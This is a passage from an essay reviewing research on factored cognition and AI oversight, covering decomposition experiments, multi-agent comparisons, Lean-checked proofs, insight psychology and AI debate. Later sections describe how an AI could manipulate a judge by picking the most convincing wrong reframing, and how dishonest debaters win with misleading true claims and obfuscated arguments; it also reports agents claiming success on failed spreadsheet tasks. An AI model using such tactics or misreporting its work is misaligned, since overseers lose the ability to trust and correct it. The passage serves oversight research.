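If the problem needs reframing, better notes can pass on a mistaken view of it. In research on how people pass tool improvements from one user to the next, explaining why the tool worked sometimes made the next user do worse. The researchers suspected that having a theory made people stop experimenting too soon.

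### Judging one step of an argument

Ought's 2020 study of film reviews split up the checking of an answer rather than the search for one. An expert read a whole Roger Ebert review and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. In both cases, the expert then argued that the claim was true. Quotes from the review supported the claim directly in a depth-1 argument, and supported it through subclaims in a depth-2 argument. A second expert picked out quotes that undermined each step.

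The judges never saw the review. Each judge looked at one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. They guessed correctly on 20 of the 51 claims, which is no better than chance, so any success at greater depths had to come from the arguments.

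| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to let few false claims through. At depth 2, the chosen rule took almost the lowest of the judges' estimates for a step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if about three quarters of the judges put it above 50%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

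People who saw only one step could still tell some good arguments from bad ones. But the study didn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, and the case for factored oversight depends on deeper trees doing better. The effect of one extra level may be too small to detect.

Under the ordinary rule, nine false claims passed. In eight of those cases, the judges hadn't noticed that evidence was missing, though they could assess what was in front of them.

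In other cases, the evidence against a claim was spread too thinly. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Someone who read the whole review could tell, partly because one of the activists had graduated from college, but it was hard to fit the clues into a rebuttal of 200 characters. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quote and $t$ the full text, then

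$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

The rules partly explain the poor result. The second expert could reply only with quotes, so they could not write "nothing here shows that they are still at school", as a debater could. But the test was easier in another respect, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and looked for ones that suited short arguments.

### Plans that the workers can't change

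Companies and researchers have long divided work among strangers on the internet, usually through a workflow, which is a sequence of small tasks designed in advance. Workflows are good for jobs like labelling images but have been much less successful in design and engineering. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six teams that used workflows to develop web software. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but they often stopped workers from changing the plan when the work did not go as the designer had expected. Retelny and her colleagues argue that all sufficiently complex work needs such changes, so fixed workflows may have a basic limit that more ingenious design cannot remove.

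Byrnes made the same complaint about his laser, whose problems were sometimes best solved by changing the algorithm. The six case studies can't show how much a fixed plan hurts a team's results, because they included no teams that were free to change their plans. Other experiments suggest that letting the plan change helps. Some of the same researchers hired online workers into temporary organisations that could restructure themselves during the work, and these completed projects in product design, software development and game production. In a field experiment on short stories, one crowd alternated between choosing a broad goal for the next draft and splitting that goal into small edits. It wrote better stories than a crowd that kept improving the draft without choosing goals.

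A tree could copy this by having some workers reconsider the split as results come in. But those workers would need to see enough of the whole problem to know that the split was wrong, and factored cognition is meant to work without anyone seeing that much.

### A million correct steps

Some jobs have a plan that never needs to change. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Their system, MAKER, used fresh calls to the model for every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

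If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will typically go wrong after about 100 moves. MAKER therefore asks for each move repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is correct with probability $p$ and there is only one tempting wrong answer, which gets the remaining votes. The chance of an error then follows from a short argument:

1. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer $k$ ahead, and switch every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead.
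2. The original sequence has $k$ more correct votes than wrong ones, and the switched sequence has the reverse. The original is therefore $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely.
3. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it gives the odds that the vote ends correctly.

The probability of an error at one step is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k} \approx \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k.$$

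With $p = 0.99$, each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of an error at one step | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, got roughly one move in a thousand wrong when its answers were short. A lead of three votes was enough for MAKER to complete the puzzle without a mistake. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more voting per step.

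The steps have to be small, or this would take too many calls. If each call handled 1,000 moves at the same 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and MAKER would need several of those to agree.

Voting removes errors that vary from one call to the next, but not a mistake that most calls make. If a step is so confusing that only 40% of votes are correct, collecting more votes makes the result worse. The correct answer wins 16% of the time when an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, and 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

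Even rare shared mistakes would ruin a long task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical model of when teams of agents help, includes an example in which each call fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and a fraction $\rho$ of the failures occur in every call at once. Voting then cannot reduce the error rate below $\rho\varepsilon$. If both are 1%, at least one step in 10,000 would fail on average, which is about 105 errors in a task as long as MAKER's.

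Meyerson and colleagues found signs of shared errors. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors, because such answers tended to come from calls where the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

No such warning sign appears when every worker misrepresents the problem in the same way, because their answers can be short, tidy and unanimous. MAKER didn't face this difficulty, because every prompt included the strategy for solving the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately included it to study how reliably models execute a plan, separately from whether they can come up with it. (Models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one.) The team also had agents propose ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers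 and vote on the proposals. The early results were promising, but multiplication, like the puzzle, has a well-known decomposition. The team leaves open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that is too hard to discover.

### Teams of models against single models

A team of five models that exchange messages for several rounds uses far more computation than one model that answers once, so a fair comparison gives the single model a similar budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine published studies on this basis. In 123 of the comparisons, a team had beaten a single model that answered once. In 53 of those 123, the advantage vanished or reversed when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below single models that voted in this way or had a matched budget.

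In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote on the answers the five agents gave before reading each other's was right 74.7% of the time. The gain came from having five answers, and the debate reduced it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability $a$, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability $b$. The agents' accuracy then drifts towards

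$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, then $p^*$ is 75%. Agents that start at 60% improve by talking, but agents that start at 80% get worse.

Other comparisons have found similar results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same amount of thinking on questions that take several linked steps to answer. The single agents did as well or better. They argue that this is because a summary can lose information but can't add any. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team uses more computation. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic only tied with a single agent, even with two to three times as much computation.

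These results matter less for factored oversight than they seem to. They show that splitting a task often fails to make a capable model more capable, but an overseer splits work because nobody can judge all of it at once. An overseer might accept a score a few points lower if people can then check the work. Also, when all the agents read the same prompt, none has evidence the others lack, so the results don't show how well agents do when each sees only a part.

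Tasks that do divide the evidence are a closer match, and results on them are worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent some of the clues to a four-way choice and let the agents debate, and they chose correctly less often than random guessing would. This was one experiment with one open-weight model, but a small example shows why divided evidence can be hard to use. Three workers each see one flipped fair coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two coins give no information about the answer, but all three settle it. If each worker reports only how likely "odd" is given their own coin, they will all answer 50%, and no way of combining those answers helps. The workers would succeed if they reported their coins instead, but somebody has to know to ask for that.

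*WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct. Dividing the proof into subgoals made the system's progress easier for people to follow. With Gemini 3, it also worked better than a single continuous attempt, but with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models it worked worse.

*SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 221 spreadsheet tasks to measure how adding a manager agent that splits up tasks affects failures. The manager raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the share of tasks on which the system delivered a wrong spreadsheet and reported success fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the difference was tasks that the system now reported as unfinished. An overseer would prefer this, because a failure does much less harm when the system reports it.

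In the same study, one agent reviewed each action. When it judged whether the subtask was now complete, 76% of its verdicts were negative, mostly because later steps were still to come. The figure was 4% when it judged only whether the action had achieved its own purpose. A reviewer that judges each step against the final goal can therefore reject good work.

Changing the operations available to the agents had by far the largest effect. The agents normally had about 30 high-level operations, such as creating a chart or a summary table. When Chen and colleagues replaced these with eight basic ones, such as selecting and setting cells, the success rate fell by 47.1 points. The system then passed only tasks that an untouched spreadsheet would also have passed. The available operations are part of a problem's representation, so a better representation helped far more here than a finer split.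 The comparison isn't clean, because each high-level operation also automates much of the work. The researchers also supplied those operations, so the agents didn't have to invent them.

### Proofs with a known plan

Some work in mathematics also starts from a plan. One example is formalising a proof, which means rewriting it in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) mentions LeanMarathon, an AI system that divides this work. LeanMarathon keeps a blueprint of the proof and a record of which results depend on which, so it can develop several parts at once and repair one part without redoing the others.

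This kind of work suits decomposition almost perfectly. A published proof already divides its theorem into smaller results. Each result's formal statement specifies what an agent must prove and what it may assume, so the agent doesn't need to understand the rest. A computer then checks every step, including the steps that join the pieces. The 41 programmers in the relay had none of these advantages when they passed on their faulty line.

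A plan can also help when no proof exists yet. Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested their own system on a problem from Donald Knuth. The problem starts with a cube of $m \times m \times m$ points, with an arrow from each point to the next one in each of three directions, wrapping round at the edges. The task is to divide the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point once. For even $m$, an earlier search by AI agents had found a simple set of rules. A computer had confirmed the rules for sizes up to 2,000, but nobody had proved that they always work. The system didn't have to find the rules, but it had to deal with many exceptional cases. It wrote a 46-page draft of a proof for these rules and a 75-page draft for a second set.

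### Deciding when to split

Lin and colleagues designed their system for open problems to delay splitting a problem until there is a plan. At first, many agents work on strategies for the entire problem, trying different reformulations and criticizing each other's ideas. A strategy passes the system's "readiness gate" only if its main idea is stable and no open question is likely to change the target or the structure of the argument. Separate agents then prove the sections, using a list of which sections depend on which. If a final review of the whole proof undermines the strategy, the system goes back to exploring.

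With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system proved 54% of 300 research-level theorems in computer science, while the model alone proved 30%. The system also used much more computation, so the comparison can't show how much the delay or the splitting contributed.

The readiness gate is in effect a rule that an insight problem should stay whole until somebody has a representation in which it can be divided. Lin and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. When most agents develop versions of the same idea, the system may lose a rarer, distinct idea as it merges their proposals. And when a section keeps failing, the system, like fixed workflows, retries it with the same boundaries, even though the boundaries may be the problem. They suggest exploring each family of ideas separately and redrawing the plan around a section that fails.

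In this evidence, workers who see only a part do well when somebody has already found a good description of the whole and each part has a clear test of success. The Tower of Hanoi and the formalisation of a published proof meet both conditions. Workers do badly when the meaning of a part depends on the rest, as in the film reviews, or when the plan has to change, as in the web projects. The comparison is loose, because the successes also used far more computation than 48 hours of volunteers' time provided.

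None of these experiments gradually increased the size of teams working on problems that need a reframing, where Christiano's side and its critics expect different results. Such an experiment would be cheap to run with models. Researchers would have to invent new puzzles, because the solutions to the chessboard and nine-dots puzzles appear many times in models' training data. They would first need to measure how often one solver working alone succeeds on the new puzzles.

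## Whether a reframing can be checked once it has been found

People may be able to check a reframing by answering subquestions even if they can't find it that way, as with the chessboard's colour argument. Computer scientists expect such gaps between finding and checking to be common. Most believe, though nobody has proved it, that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't find one quickly.

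### A counterexample that is quick to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that send each point in space to another point, where every new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones and the coordinates can be complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. Where it isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, because neighbouring points go to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two points end up in the same place.

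On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample in a short social media post. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) reports that he had used the company's model Fable 5. The map is

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}.$$

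Checking it takes two steps:

1. Calculate the determinant, which is $-2$ at every point.
2. Apply the map to $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. All three go to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so the map isn't reversible.

Both steps are easy to divide among workers. One could confirm that the last coordinate of the second point becomes $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$, and nine others could each compute one of the derivatives in the determinant. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with a proof assistant on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

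Finding the map is harder than checking it. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains why a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. The map's highest degree is seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has $\binom{21}{3} - 1 = 1{,}329$ coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip.) The map's three components are polynomials of degree at most seven, with at most 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust.

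This count rules out blind search, but not every way of working in steps. After the announcement, mathematicians found a geometric explanation, which Tao retells in simpler terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$, so it can arise in three ways, as $L_1$ times $L_2L_3$, $L_2$ times $L_1L_3$, or $L_3$ times $L_1L_2$. Multiplication therefore isn't reversible overall, but with a suitable restriction on the polynomials it is reversible locally, because after a small change it is still clear which factor was the linear one. The remaining step is to show that the permitted pairs of polynomials form ordinary three-dimensional space under a change of coordinates.

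Tao points out that one can work towards these three properties separately. So the problem decomposes once somebody thinks of it as multiplying polynomials. The people who checked the original map didn't need that idea, because they could do all the arithmetic in the original coordinates.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was about 17 million lines long, written in the proof language Lean, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at a page a minute would take about two working years.

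Nobody had to read the formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to know that it was correct, because a computer checks such a proof all the way down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, which matters because Lean itself had had a bug that let it do so. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled all 175,187 files and ran a second checker over the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems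 depend, without errors.

This is factored evaluation at its most successful. The checker can establish the theorem by confirming that each step is correct, without understanding the strategy. But the check doesn't explain the proof. The day after the certification, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide to the proof, written with three AI models, that still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove.

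People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$". In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although no proof of it would pass.

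A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case for checking. Well before there was a proof, its statement was in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it. Experts had examined it, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

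Other statements are much harder to check. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, whose statement alone takes over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

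Readers can check a long statement one definition at a time, but they have to know what each definition should be. That knowledge usually exists for mathematical terms. But an overseer who wants to know whether a plan is "safe" would have to define the word before a computer could check anything.

### When a solution feels right

Most reframings don't come with a proof that can be checked. If someone suggests that a city's traffic problem is really a housing problem, whoever judges the suggestion will rely partly on whether it makes the facts seem to fit together, so it matters how often ideas that feel this way are right.

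Salvi and colleagues (2016) found that, in the laboratory, solutions people reported as insights were more likely to be correct than those they had worked out step by step. This held for three-word puzzles, anagrams, picture-and-word riddles and fragmented drawings, according to *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* (Threadgold, Marsh and Ball, 2018). *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports that in a later sample of more than 400 people, 63% of the answers to three-word puzzles that came by insight were correct, compared with 38% of those worked out step by step (d = 0.70, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Two other tasks showed gaps of about the same size.

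This doesn't mean that insight is the more reliable method, because much of the difference could come from unfinished reasoning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight tends to arrive complete or not at all, while someone reasoning step by step has a partial answer when time runs out and may offer it as a guess. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, contrast Salvi's result with Metcalfe's earlier finding that people often gave a plausible wrong answer while feeling very close to the solution. They suggest that the results may differ because of the tasks or how the researchers measured insight.

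Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 students videos of 37 magic tricks and asked how each trick worked. The students rated the strength of their Aha experience from 0 to 100, without being told whether they were right. Correct solutions averaged 66.5 and incorrect ones 52.3, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. But 417 of the 1,124 incorrect solutions (37%) were rated higher than the average correct one.

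Only 654 solutions were correct. Unless about 64% of them scored above the average for correct solutions, most of the solutions with a strong Aha were wrong. Danek and Wiley's instructions contributed to this by encouraging students to offer ideas they weren't sure of. Still, a feeling that is more likely with correct answers can accompany more wrong ones if wrong ones are common enough.

The wrong insights felt slightly different from the correct ones. A stronger Aha was associated with relief only when the solution was correct, and with surprise only when it was incorrect. Both associations were weak, so a judge couldn't use them to tell whether a particular insight was true.

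### Producing a false insight

Researchers can also cause false insights deliberately. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022), Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues had 150 students study lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve four anagrams after each list. The letters of one anagram spelled "endanger", but the researchers had arranged them to look like "gardener". Students reported an Aha for a wrong answer on 37% of these misleading anagrams and on 7% to 9% of the others.

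A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the effects of the related words and the misleading arrangement separately and together. False insights occurred on 24% of the trap anagrams when people had seen both, 12% with only the related words, 7% with only the arrangement, and 9% with neither. The false insights felt almost as strong as the true ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 on a ten-point scale in the first experiment (d = 0.22) and 5.4 against 6.1 in the second (d = 0.35).

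Anagrams are easy to check step by step by counting the letters. "Gardener" is not an anagram of "endanger" because it has two Rs and one N, while "endanger" has one R and two Ns. But the anagram disappeared as soon as people indicated that they had an answer, so anyone who felt sure too early could no longer check.

An Aha about one thing may even make a different claim seem truer. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, showed people statements such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". Participants had 15 seconds to unscramble the last word ("illusion"), then rated the statement's truth from 1 to 12 and reported whether they had had an Aha. In two samples of 1,500 people each, ratings averaged 7.2 with an Aha and 6.4 without (d = 0.23) in the first, and 7.3 and 6.5 (d = 0.25) in the second. In a further experiment, which recruited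 1,564 people but included fewer than half of them in the analysis, the effect disappeared when people solved the anagram ten seconds before they saw the statement.

Another possible explanation is that someone who already doubts free will may find the word "illusion" more easily, and so have an Aha because they agree with the statement. The delay would remove this effect too, because those participants solved the anagram without seeing the statement. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that the most believable statements produced about as many Ahas as the least believable. But this compares statements, so it doesn't show whether each person had more Ahas on the statements they believed.

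### Ideas without a single right answer

Anagrams and magic tricks have definite answers, while a new framing of a problem may be useful without being simply correct. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations. It first reanalyses diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. The participants rated each idea from 1 to 7 at the time and again six months later.

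| Ideas | First rating | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an Aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without an Aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an Aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without an Aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' Aha ideas lost value, and they lost most of their initial lead over the writers' other ideas. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists usually work on problems with a definite answer, so their sense of insight can track whether they have found it. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and only the participants judged the ideas.

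The researchers therefore had 100 people online attempt both kinds of task, 30 three-word puzzles and thinking of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. Two independent judges scored the uses for creativity. Within each person, the strength of insight had an average rank correlation of .59 with correctness on the puzzles, but only .16 with the judges' scores. For each extra point of insight on a ten-point scale, people rated their own ideas 0.27 points more creative on a five-point scale, while the judges' scores rose by 0.08.

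The contrast is probably smaller than these correlations imply. People who couldn't solve a three-word puzzle had to enter their best guess, and they would report little insight for an answer they knew was a guess, which would raise the correlation for puzzles. Even so, the study suggests that feelings of insight are least informative when there is no independent check, which is when a judge would most want to rely on them.

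### A judge who is offered a reframing

Applying these results to oversight requires extrapolating from laboratory puzzles. The participants found their own solutions within seconds or minutes, and none judged a reframing proposed by an AI. A judge who reads someone else's idea may be more sceptical. For example, directly relevant hints often let people solve matchstick problems without an Aha experience.

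Subtler hints may have the opposite effect. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* describes an experiment with hints that solvers couldn't report having seen. When such a hint pointed to the right answer, the odds that a correct solution felt like an insight were 1.87 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. An AI that leads a judge towards a conclusion might therefore produce more conviction than one that states it openly. The AI would also control much of what the judge reads beforehand, as the researchers did with their lists of gardening words.

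Suppose that one in ten of an AI's proposed reframings is right. Suppose also that a wrong one gives the judge a strong Aha 37% of the time, the figure from the magic tricks, and a right one 55% of the time, which is a guess. After a strong Aha, the chance that the reframing is right rises from 10% to about 14%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.55}{0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.37} \approx 0.14.$$

Suppose the AI has learned to predict what will convince this judge, and whenever it lacks a right reframing, it picks the most convincing of five wrong ones. If each wrong one has an independent 37% chance of producing a strong Aha, at least one will do so about 90% of the time. A strong Aha would then lower the chance that the reframing is right to about 6%. Training an AI on judges' approval could encourage this kind of selection even if nobody intended it.

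Waiting before reaching a verdict might help, but the ten-second delay is weak evidence for that because it came before people saw the statement, not after it had impressed them. A better safeguard is to look for consequences of the reframing that someone could check without accepting it. The Jacobian counterexample allows this because people who know nothing about factoring cubics can check its three points. Similarly, someone who never saw the gardening words could count the letters in "gardener". A factored scheme is well suited to this kind of check because it can send the consequences to judges who haven't seen the AI's presentation. For the traffic proposal, they might look at whether commutes had shortened in cities that built homes near workplaces. That evidence would be useful, but it wouldn't settle the question the way arithmetic settles the Jacobian case.

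Difficulty finding a solution and difficulty checking it are therefore separate obstacles. Factored generation works poorly on problems in the bottom row of the table below, and factored evaluation works poorly on those in the right-hand column. Describing a problem differently can also move it to another cell, as Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample shows.

| | Easy to check by steps | Hard to check by steps |
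|---|---|---|
| **Easy to find by steps** | A solution to the Tower of Hanoi | A long argument for a false conclusion, built from plausible steps |
| **Hard to find by steps** | The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | An original idea for a novel |

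## Whether checking the parts finds a flaw in the whole

A long argument for a false conclusion can consist almost entirely of correct steps. If an overseer checks a few steps at random, they will probably all pass. Debate can help, because one of the two AIs can win by finding the bad step and showing it to the judge. But this only works if that AI can find the step, and experiments with human debaters suggest that it often can't.

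### What unlimited debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues supported debate with a theorem from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they need. The theory treats a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. In the theorem, a polynomial-time program stands in for the human judge, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE.

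| Class | Problems in the class | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time | No help |
| NP | A computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time | One AI, to supply the proof |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Two AIs that debate |
| NEXP | "Yes" has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long | Two AIs that debate, with cross-examination |

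A weak judge can do this in a debate about counting prime numbers, using the same halving method as in the dispute about the Tower of Hanoi. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. If she says 15 for the numbers up to 50 and 11 for the rest, Bob points to the upper half, which contains 10. Alice then has to split that half, and so on, until she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and test whether 91 is prime.

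*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes extending this result to NEXP by adding cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has reached. A dishonest debater therefore can't adapt its story to the part under discussion without risking a contradiction that the opponent can show to the judge. In theory, a person could then rely on a proof too long for anyone to write down, if they could understand any single step.

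The judge's share of the work can be tiny. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made up of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. If there are about a million operations ($2^{20}$), the judge reads 20 bits to learn where Bob is pointing and three more to check that operation.

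All these results assume that Bob can locate the mistake. In the prime-counting debate, he needs the true count for each half of the range. With unlimited computing power he can compute both counts, but a real AI may detect that the total is wrong without being able to identify which half contains the mistake.

### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in every role. The questions were physics problems about things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they couldn't solve the problems themselves.

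Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules required both sides to state explicit claims and object to specific ones. Others made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination. A person can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions in place of a saved copy of the debater.

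Another tactic was to mislead using only true claims. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe because it passed its last inspection and the inspectors examined every cable. Both claims are true, but the inspection was 30 years ago. If Bob must dispute one of these claims, he loses. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is a "meta-debate", an extra question in every round about whose answer looks better given everything both sides have said in that round. Bob can choose to argue about that question and point out the inspection's date.

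In Ought's arguments about film reviews, judges missed gaps where the subclaims didn't support the conclusion. Meta-debate can address this kind of gap if the honest debater notices it and can explain it to the judge. It doesn't help when the subclaims do imply the conclusion and one of them is false, but nobody knows which.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for this last problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long and neither can find its few flawed steps. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied.

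A little logic shows why this can be easy. Suppose that F is false and Alice wants to defend it. She picks a statement A that nobody can readily decide, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together, the claims "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true" imply F. If A is true, the "if" claim is false. If A is false, the "if" claim counts as true in logic, but the first claim is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can't tell which without deciding whether A is true. Alice can defend each claim the same way, using a new undecided statement each time. She then has four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

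In a physics debate, the extra statements also have to sound relevant. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer. By repeating this, they either end up defending something true or collect enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

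The evidence for how often this works is informal. Barnes and Christiano published examples but no success rates, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### The factors of a very large number

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If $n$ is a prime greater than 2, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. More reliable tests of this sort work quickly on very large numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor them.

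Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any factors apart from 1 and itself. Bob, who is honest, shows that it fails a test for primes and gives a proof that the test is correct. Alice picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no factor up to $X$.
- RSA-2048 has no factor above $X$.

Bob knows that Alice must be wrong somewhere. But if he could always tell which part of a range contains a factor, he could factor the number. The smaller prime is below $2^{1024}$, so about 1,024 correct choices would identify it. Alice can likewise claim that a step in Bob's proof must be wrong but that she doesn't know which. If the judge checks steps at random, every step of Bob's proof will pass, but so will almost every step of Alice's argument.

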